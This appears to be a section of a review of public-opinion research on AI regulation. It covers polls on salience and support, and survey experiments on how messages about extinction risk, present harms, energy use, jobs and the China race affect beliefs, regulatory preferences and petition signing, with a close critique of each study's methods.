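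The American result helps explain two polls on international rules that seem to conflict. Fox found voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate with other countries or act independently, with six in ten Republicans wanting to act independently. The AI Policy Institute's poll, which compared shared safety standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, found 55% in support and 26% opposed, with Republicans in favor by 49% to 33%. If many Americans have no settled preference, the comparison with aviation could easily sway them.

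Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that dominant approaches to regulation are systematically out of line with what citizens want, and that the American approach fits worst. Their results support this on safety and government control, but not on international rules, for which Americans showed no preference. Every proposal in the experiment was a regulation, and none included trade-offs, so respondents could rate a proposal poorly but could not choose cheaper services or faster medical research instead.

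Two studies differ on whether trust predicts support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 American survey that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favor regulation, and that those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment found no significant effect of either kind of trust on whether people think AI requires regulation. The difference may come from the countries, the year or the questions, since Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or banning AI. Perceived risk predicted support for regulation in both studies.

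### Support and salience

Navigator Research measured salience by asking Americans to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. In December 2025, 7% included AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was level with crime and taxes. Sixty-one percent picked inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% to 66%. AI's salience therefore tripled without a large shift in opinion on regulation.

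Questions that leave out other issues make AI seem more pressing. In the Fox News poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but they did not have to compare its urgency with that of other issues, such as food prices. The time frame also matters, because a voter may expect AI to be a serious problem by 2030 and still want Congress to deal with rents first. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

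Rankings can also understate concern about AI, because much of that concern is about how AI will affect other things people care about. Someone who fears that AI will take her job may tick "jobs and the economy" and leave AI off her list. *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and found that they expected AI to make their lives worse in personal ways, such as by eroding relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) says that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. One would expect this if many people believe in the danger but few rank it near the top.

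### Weak opinions and interested pollsters

People often answer survey questions they have never thought about, and their answers might change with their mood or the question order. The Annenberg center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. Their answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. For answers about local data centers, the correlation was 0.55. Even people's reports of how often they used AI, a factual question, correlated at only 0.66. Some of the change in opinion was real, since opposition to data centers rose from 49% to 61%, and random answers would not all shift in one direction.

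Opinions seem weaker on the details of policy. Only 1% of the center's respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little, but 33% were unsure about the question Congress has been fighting over, whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

A poll's sponsor can influence its results without fabricating anything, by choosing the questions, the answer options and the headline figures. Seismic, for instance, exists to make responsible AI a public priority, and it used its survey to identify groups ready for civic action. Repeating a question does not remove the sponsor's influence. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in competitive districts and states prefer guardrails to no regulation, close to its national figure of 78%. These figures show that voters in different places respond to this choice in much the same way, but they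 are little evidence of how voters would respond to a different choice.

Who sponsors a poll seems to matter little on the broad question of regulating AI. Fox News, two universities and Navigator Research all found large majorities for more regulation or for putting the public's protection first. The sponsor's choices matter more for figures that other pollsters have not checked, such as the 86% support for an off switch. In that poll, the institute did not tell voters what an off switch would be or what it would cost.

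### Why a majority is not a mandate

A pollster can find a majority for mandatory guardrails, or a majority for a ban if guardrails aren't offered as an option. Neither group chose its policy in an election, where voters choose between candidates and have to weigh AI against each candidate's other policies. A month before the 2026 midterms, AI was among the top five issues for only a fifth of Americans, so many who wanted stricter rules could have voted for someone who opposed them. The exit poll that grouped AI with data centers cannot show how often that happened.

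Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates. In early 2026 the Annenberg center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 24% said "about the same" on AI regulation, a larger share than in any other area. Labow reported that in September 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

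Opponents of regulation have no mandate either, and they have less support in the polls. Only 8% of the Annenberg center's respondents thought the government had done too much. Perhaps one voter in six would support stopping states from regulating AI before Congress has written a federal law.

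## Experiments on how messages change opinion

People who follow technology news tend to like AI more than other people do. That doesn't show that the news persuaded them, because enthusiasts are more likely to read it. *Artists or art thieves* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) found that, among 1,035 Americans, those who followed technology news or watched science fiction were more supportive of AI image generators. To test the effect of messages directly, the study also randomly assigned participants to read different tweets, some treating AI images as real art and others expressing artists' concerns or outrage.

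If a coin toss decides who reads a message, enthusiasts and skeptics are equally likely to read it. In a large sample, the people who read it and the people who don't will therefore be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. If their later answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message must have caused the difference.

Researchers can rarely assign real news at random, because editors choose their own stories, readers choose their own outlets, and a big story reaches everyone at once. Most experiments on AI messages therefore take place in online surveys, where participants read a short text and answer questions a few minutes later.

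### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics of the loss-of-control account often say talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

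Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individual readers from those harms. In 2024 they ran three experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each experiment had different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

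The treatment groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of opening text. One group read only about existential threats, another about present dangers, and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability, in wording that mixed it up with likelihood. They asked about likelihood and impact separately in May, and about all three in June. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

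| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
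| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is how often chance would produce an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. The adjusted p-value allows for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi specified 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

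Six of the seven effects in the table are positive, whereas they would be negative if extinction warnings distracted people. Only the first effect remains statistically significant after the adjustment. The warnings did change beliefs about their own subject, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale.

The exception is the rating of impact in May, which fell by 0.42 points and just missed the 5% threshold after adjustment. In June, with more participants, it rose slightly. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. The experiments also differed in that half of the May participants were British and each rated only one statement about present harms, whereas the June participants rated all of them. A small distraction effect is still possible under some conditions, but a large one is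 unlikely. A calculation from the June p-values suggests that none of the ten-point ratings fell by more than about 0.2 points.

Participants rated present harms above existential ones on both capability and likelihood. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harm could mean the end of humanity. The ten-point scale may have left too little room to rate that above job losses and biased decisions, or people may not take such questions literally.

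The experiments have two weaknesses as tests of distraction. First, participants rated each danger separately, so nobody had to give up concern about one to express concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, but their published test uses the ratings. Second, everyone in the control group had lived through 2023, when the media widely reported AI scientists' warnings of extinction. If those warnings had already distracted people, five more headlines might have added little, and the experiments would not have shown the effect.

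Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion than the results allow. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, treats the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

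The distraction claim may be more plausible for institutions than for individuals. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. An experiment in which researchers choose the headlines can't show whether an editor dropped a story about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

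*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one institutional version of the claim, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. This would require the talk to have caused the investment, and the investment to have crowded out work on present harms. The paper's simpler explanation for the timing is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people worry. The paper gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives distract from current harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation, though they could do that without mentioning extinction.

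Records of what institutions did would be better evidence here than more survey experiments. For instance, the critics would have a stronger case if foundations cut grants for work on bias when they began funding work on catastrophic risk.

### AI's environmental effects

A message can change what people believe about AI without much affecting the policies they want. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured both effects in an experiment with 2,142 Americans, also recruited through Prolific.

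Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two other groups read that adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland. Within each pair, one text credited the claim to a scientist or scientific study and the other to a news article. A control group read neither claim. Participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100.

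| Question | Control group's average | Effect of positive texts | Effect of negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI affect the environment well or badly? | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI affect humanity well or badly? | 32.8 | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling? | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

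Both texts changed beliefs about the environment about five times as much as they changed support for regulation. This fits the weighting formula if the environment carries about a fifth of the weight in people's attitudes to regulating AI companies, but the estimates are too rough to rely on that fraction.

The evidence on regulation is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the p-value for that effect was 0.069. For the negative texts, the p-value was 0.027 on the planned one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and 0.053 on an ordinary two-sided test. The effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the researchers had planned the sample to detect effects twice that size.

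The effect on subsidies was large because readers of the positive texts had just seen an argument for the subsidy. Those texts were about saving energy in buildings, and the subsidy was for heating and cooling buildings. The negative texts were mostly about chatbots and search, so the result doesn't show that good news generally moves opinion on subsidies more than bad news does.

Reading a text made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about four or five points on a 100-point scale. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that many had not tried to reconcile AI's energy use with the energy it could save.

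Random assignment also keeps groups comparable only if researchers don't later exclude different kinds of people from each one. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who couldn't say at the end that the study was about AI and the environment. But people in the control group, who had read nothing about the environment, were more likely to give a wrong answer such as "employment." The researchers therefore relaxed the rule, which kept 111 people they would otherwise have excluded. Most results were similar under both rules, but the negative texts' effect on support for subsidies was statistically significant only under the relaxed one.

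### Articles about benefits and risks

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used longer texts. In May 2024, 829 Americans read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, including better medical diagnosis and personalized lessons. Another 877 read a similar article about its risks, such as students no longer learning to write. A control group of 1,330 read only a short definition of AI.

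People rated how they expected AI to affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on seven-point scales. The article about benefits made these expectations more positive by 0.40 points, and the article about risks made them more negative by 0.80. The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced trust in science to solve problems by 0.22. The article about benefits had no detectable effect on either.

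These effects may be somewhat too large, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so this rule removed inattentive people only from the other groups. More attentive people might hold different views of AI to begin with.

Shorter messages seem to change opinion less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested two one-sentence frames, one about social progress and one that likened AI to Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the first, 55% among those who read the second and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films made no difference. When the FrameWorks Institute tested definitions of AI, 21% of participants said their understanding had changed.

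The experiments used different scales, but expressing each effect as a share of its scale's full range allows a rough comparison.

| Message | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article about AI's risks | 13% more negative | 3.5% higher |
| Article about AI's benefits | 7% more positive | No detectable change |
| Texts about AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | 15% more negative | 2.7% higher |
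| Texts about energy savings (Brodeur and colleagues) | 10% more positive | 2.1% lower (not significant) |

By the same measure, Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 6% to 7%. In both experiments in the table, warnings changed beliefs about four or five times as much as they changed support for regulation.

One reason the messages changed views on regulation less than views on AI's effects may be that many participants already favored regulation, which left fewer people to persuade. Another is that a question about AI's effects closely matches what the participant has just read. Some people may repeat the text, or give the answer they think the researchers want, without having changed their minds. A question about regulation is less closely tied to the text, so the smaller changes in those answers may better reflect real persuasion.

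### The race with China

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have tested how the China-race frame affects Americans' views on AI regulation. This is a serious gap because the frame is so common. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the frame crowds out meaningful policy and undermines international cooperation, but whether the frame persuades voters is a separate question. The polls in which voters preferred strict rules to staying ahead of China don't answer it either, because every respondent saw the same wording.

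GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the closest test, an experiment that predates ChatGPT. Some Americans read one of three short messages. One quoted a senior national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

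Only the Musk message had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Testing three messages on two questions gave six chances to find an effect. At the usual 5% threshold, at least one would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Each message also had a different speaker, so the result can't show whether people responded to Musk or to his argument.

The official's message may have failed because everyone, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the added effect of an argument for investment, not the effect of hearing about the race. Participants also saw little conflict between the policies, since their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). A message about the race might have more effect on people who think they have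 to choose between them.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a newer test in which about half of 42 people from a LessWrong chat group imagined being president during an AI crisis with China. Participants then estimated the chances of various kinds of cooperation. With about 21 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only effects of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or larger, about eight times the effect of Brodeur and colleagues' negative texts on support for regulation. Members of such a group have also probably thought about AI far more than most voters.

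### Who delivers the message

A warning about AI may be more persuasive if it comes from a scientist rather than a company that sells AI, or from a politician the listener already supports. The best published evidence on AI comes from Brodeur and colleagues, who found that it made little difference whether they attributed a text to a scientist or a journalist. The effects differed significantly on only one of many outcomes, interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

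But neither of their messengers had an obvious political side or a stake in the answer. Readers might respond very differently to President Trump or Senator Sanders, and Democrats and Republicans might move in opposite directions, which an average across both parties would hide.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analyzed American news coverage and the cues that elites give the public about AI. They then randomly varied both the content and the source of messages in a representative survey. The messages concerned racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models, and the main outcome was support for policies to regulate AI. The abstract gives no results.

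As with the China-race frame, no experiment published in 2026 seems to fill the gap. Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would write the rules, but not who told participants about them. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that varies only the message. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem, and then ask about AI regulation. The third video is useful because a control group that watched nothing would differ from the others in effort and boredom as well as in what it had learned. They had posted no results when they registered the trial.

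### Decay, repetition and opposing messages

Participants in these experiments answered within minutes of reading. None of the published results come from asking the same people again a week or a month later, and Brodeur and colleagues list how long the effects last as a question for future research. If the 5.4-point rise in support for regulation halved every week, about a third of a point would remain after four weeks. But the effects may fade more slowly. GovAI's researchers suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces, citing a 2018 study by Alexander Coppock and colleagues that described such pieces as having long-lasting effects on opinion.

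Outside an experiment, people may see the same message dozens of times. Repetition could build up an effect too small to notice after one reading, or people could tire of the message and ignore it. A one-off experiment measures the effect of one more message on people who have already heard others. That effect may be smaller than the first warning's, and it is weak evidence of what a campaign lasting months would do.

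*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* describes a field experiment that was not about AI but came closer to real campaigns. Researchers recruited 48 mostly small news outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly assigned dates. Discussion of the wider policy areas on Twitter rose by 13,166 posts over the week, about 63% of a normal day's volume. Coordinated coverage can evidently get people to discuss a subject, but additional posts are better evidence that the subject has become more salient than that opinions have changed, and people who post about policy are unlike most voters.

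Public opinion about AI has so far changed slowly compared with the shifts seen in experiments. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) of Stony Brook University built an automated survey that had collected answers from 8,551 Americans by the end of May 2026. *Americans' Support for AI Development*, an earlier analysis of his data, found that support was modestly positive and had risen over the first year from April 2024, faster among Republicans than Democrats. That year brought many warnings about AI and many useful new products, and the trend doesn't show how much either affected opinion. The survey gathers only about eleven answers a day, so it would probably miss a brief change after a single speech or report.

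People hear arguments from both sides, but the *Science Communication* experiment gave each reader only benefits or only risks, and the paper called for tests in which people read both. YouGov ran a similar test in April 2023, when it asked whether people would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Fifty-eight percent supported a pause when the question came without an argument, 61% when it came with an argument in favor, and 60% when it came with arguments on both sides. Adding the opposing argument made almost no difference, but the supporting argument had raised support by only three points, so there was little effect to offset.

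## Experiments on what moves people to act

A voter who wants companies to test their AI models for safety may never do anything about it. Her signature on a petition will almost certainly not decide whether a law requiring those tests passes, and the law would protect her whether or not she signed. She may also expect the companies to win anyway, or have more pressing worries. Signing in public takes longer than telling a pollster she favors the law, and it lets strangers see her opinion.

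Researchers can measure how people react to a message through responses that demand more or less of them. The least demanding is saying which of several messages they prefer. Saying they will sign a petition takes no more effort, but it at least commits them to something. Signing it takes time and means giving up some privacy. Writing to a legislator, giving money or changing a vote over AI, as some Americans may have done in November 2026, can demand even more. Little of the published research on AI messages measures anything beyond preferences and stated intentions.

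### From intention to signature

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used a real petition to measure action. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They registered their plan in advance, but the paper has not been peer reviewed.

Everyone first answered questions about robots, AI and jobs. A control group of 3,304 then continued without reading a statement, while the others read one of three short statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons," and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the predictions and promises of the other two.

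Participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each closely matching one of the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% said they would sign a petition. The table shows each statement's effect relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
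|---|---|---|---|
| Wants policymakers to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 (not significant) | −3.4 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 (not significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |

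The pessimistic statement clearly made people want the government to act, but it didn't make them noticeably more willing to ask for action. This may be partly because the control group had just spent several minutes answering questions about AI and job losses, so the statement added less than it would have for people who hadn't been thinking about the subject. The invented politician also promised to act, which could have made a petition seem unnecessary.

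Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3%, did, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Some of the others had probably said yes to be agreeable. The survey also made signing inconvenient, because the polling company allowed the link to Change.org only on the last page, when people had finished and wanted to leave.

The people who signed a petition were more moderate than those who only said they would. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. In the control group, only about 36% of those willing to sign had chosen the balanced petition.

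Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. This is a poor guide to what a campaign could achieve, because everyone in the survey was asked directly to sign, and most Americans would never see such a request.

Unlike the experiments on opinion, this one included a follow-up survey. The 2,991 participants who answered again about two months later showed no difference between groups in demand for intervention. With roughly 750 people in each group, however, the follow-up could easily have missed a remaining effect of two or three points.

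### Whether politics puts people off

The paper's subtitle says that "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential," and the paper uses this to explain why party leaders rarely talked about AI. Politicians have little reason to give speeches about AI if those speeches make voters less willing to act.

The results support a much narrower claim. Two of the three statements reduced willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles a warning from an advocacy group, did not. The researchers could not tell whether the statements affected actual signatures, because they could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. If one in fifteen intentions leads to a signature, a three-percentage-point fall in intentions would mean about five fewer signatures in a group of 2,700, a difference too small to detect even with matching.

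Even the fall in intentions may partly reflect who was left in each group. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and some gave up. The control group had no statement and no such questions. If careless participants tend to agree to sign things, losing them only from the statement groups would make the statements appear to reduce people's intentions to act.

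The paper contains a hint that this happened. The researchers repeated their analysis without people who had made three or more mistakes on those questions, which again removed people only from the statement groups. The fall in willingness to sign grew from 3.0 to 6.4 points for the optimistic statement and from 3.5 to 6.5 for the balanced one. The researchers suggest that their main results may therefore understate the true effects. But the pessimistic statement's effect went from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 1.6. All three effects moved in the same direction by similar amounts, which is what we would expect if careful people are less willing to sign in general. The researchers adjusted for differences in age, gender, education, income and employment, and their results held, but that can't correct for differences in carefulness.

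Comparing the three statements avoids this problem, because their readers faced similar questions and dropped out at similar rates. Willingness to sign was about four points higher after the pessimistic statement than after either of the others. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that reassurance, or a mixture of reassurance and warning, leaves people less ready to act than a warning alone.

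The estimated effects also varied by country and age. In the United States, the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, the falls were between 1.4 and 3.0 points and none was statistically significant, but the samples are too small to show that the countries really differ. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points and willingness to sign any petition by 6.7. The researchers tested many subgroups, but the shift towards the pessimistic petition is too large to dismiss as a chance result.

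The paper also claims that exposure to the statements reduces polarization, which it measures as 4 × O × P, where O and P are the shares choosing the optimistic and pessimistic sides. The index is 1 if people divide evenly between the two sides and 0 if either side has no supporters. It was 0.037 lower than in the control group after the optimistic statement and 0.095 lower after the balanced one, but 0.013 higher after the pessimistic one.

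The survey hardly amounted to "politicizing" the issue, since each participant read one speech by a speaker with no name, party or opponent. When real parties fight over an issue, voters also learn which side their own party is on and whom they would help by signing. The survey also took place before AI became more salient in 2026, when more voters would have had settled views for a speech to reinforce.

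### Picking the best message

Advocates often compare messages using best–worst scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst items from short lists. Trippenbach and colleagues used it in October 2025 to find out which of 18 messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random.

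In the simplest version of the method, a message's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the percentage in which they picked it as worst. If people picked a message as best 35% of the time and as worst 15%, it would score +20. People can't call every message "very persuasive," as they can on a rating scale, so the method separates messages that ratings might leave tied.

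Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children came second and performed most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics," but in the results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

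A ranking of this kind can't show that any of the messages works. Respondents choose one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores average zero across the whole set and could be the same whether all eighteen messages move people to act or none do. People may also be bad at predicting what would move them, and the petition experiment shows how much even stated intentions can differ from actions.

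That experiment is a useful check on the winning theme, because its pessimistic statement was mostly about jobs and pay. The statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign compared with no statement. Trippenbach and colleagues report something similar from their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The two studies agree more closely about older people, who responded most strongly to the messages on jobs and children.

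Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better messages might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not enough to beat jobs.

The authors work in advocacy and policy: Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala at the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They openly argue in the paper that the public needs mobilizing. They take extinction seriously but found that warnings about it did worst, so the result doesn't simply suit their interests. However, Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its survey that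 June, and the authors chose the messages used to test those themes.

### Campaigning on concrete harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people who worry about catastrophe should campaign on harms that voters can already picture. Public anger over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, for example, could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules, and the agencies that enforce them, could later help prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues model this approach on environmental policy, in which separate concerns such as air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one lasting agenda.

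They offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. They draw all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for the first reason. The paper cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in raising public concern, though it was about mass death. The paper explains that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is plausible, but it implies that the main obstacle is unfamiliarity, in which case warnings about losing control of AI might become more effective after a serious accident.

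The paper also cites Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when AI scientists signed a one-sentence warning, but remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The timing fits the paper's argument, but searching for a topic doesn't show support for a law, and interest in a news story can fade within weeks.

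Whether or not the strategy is manipulative, it depends on rules for one danger also covering another. The authors concede that a campaign could achieve only parental controls or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without building any capacity to deal with larger risks. It could also provoke the industry into dismissing the subject as a moral panic. Rules aimed at larger risks can also miss smaller ones. For example, the European AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with enormous amounts of computation may not apply to companion chatbots.

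Children's safety is a better starting point for this strategy than jobs. A law requiring developers to test chatbots for harm to teenagers could plausibly be expanded to require tests for other dangers. People who fear for their jobs may instead want policies that would do little to keep a frontier model under control, such as a tax on companies that use robots. In the petition experiment, support for such a tax was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. Support for constraints on big technology companies rose by similar amounts after all three statements, so the warning was not especially effective at turning worry into demand for regulation.

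A campaign may not need to move most people. An analysis of Seismic's five-country survey sorted respondents into twenty groups and recommended targeting two that combined concern about AI with a habit of civic action. One of them, the "World Guardians," is older and wealthier than average, votes often and signs petitions, and 60% of its members think there is too little regulation of AI. Targeting such people is sensible, but they were already active, and the analysis did not test whether any message made them more active.

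### An evening at Harvard

An audience that chose to hear a warning about extinction seems to have received it well. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared answers from before and after the event for the 89 people whose surveys they could match.

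Audience members estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the typical change, because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Sixty-one percent gave the same answer both times, 33% gave a higher one the second time and 7% gave a lower one.

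Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them, but that is too few people to conclude that the talk reassures experts.

These people had chosen to attend an evening talk on how AI could kill everyone. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Self-selection doesn't explain why their estimates rose, but it makes them a poor guide to how other people would respond, because those who find the idea absurd probably didn't attend.

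The study also has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from everything else about the evening. People who have just listened politely to a speaker may give the answer he would like, even in an anonymous poll, and this speaker was also an author of the study. Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times likelier if upward shifts predominate than if shifts up and down are equally likely. That makes chance a poor explanation, but the ratio would be just as high if politeness had caused every shift. If more people had wanted tickets than the hall could hold, the organizers could have allocated them by lottery and surveyed those who missed out as a control group.

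Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people instinctively block out warnings of their own deaths. An hour of argument and questions may persuade people when a sentence in an online survey does not. Nobody checked whether the audience later signed anything, donated or wrote to anyone, so it is unknown whether such a session leads to action.

### Believing that action could help

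People who worry about AI may still do nothing if they think no one can control it. The FrameWorks Institute addressed this problem in its research on how to talk about AI, which involved 8,255 people. Of these, 7,867 took part in three survey experiments, which the institute says it ran between July 2022 and March 2023. The rest gave interviews, answered a pilot survey or joined group discussions.

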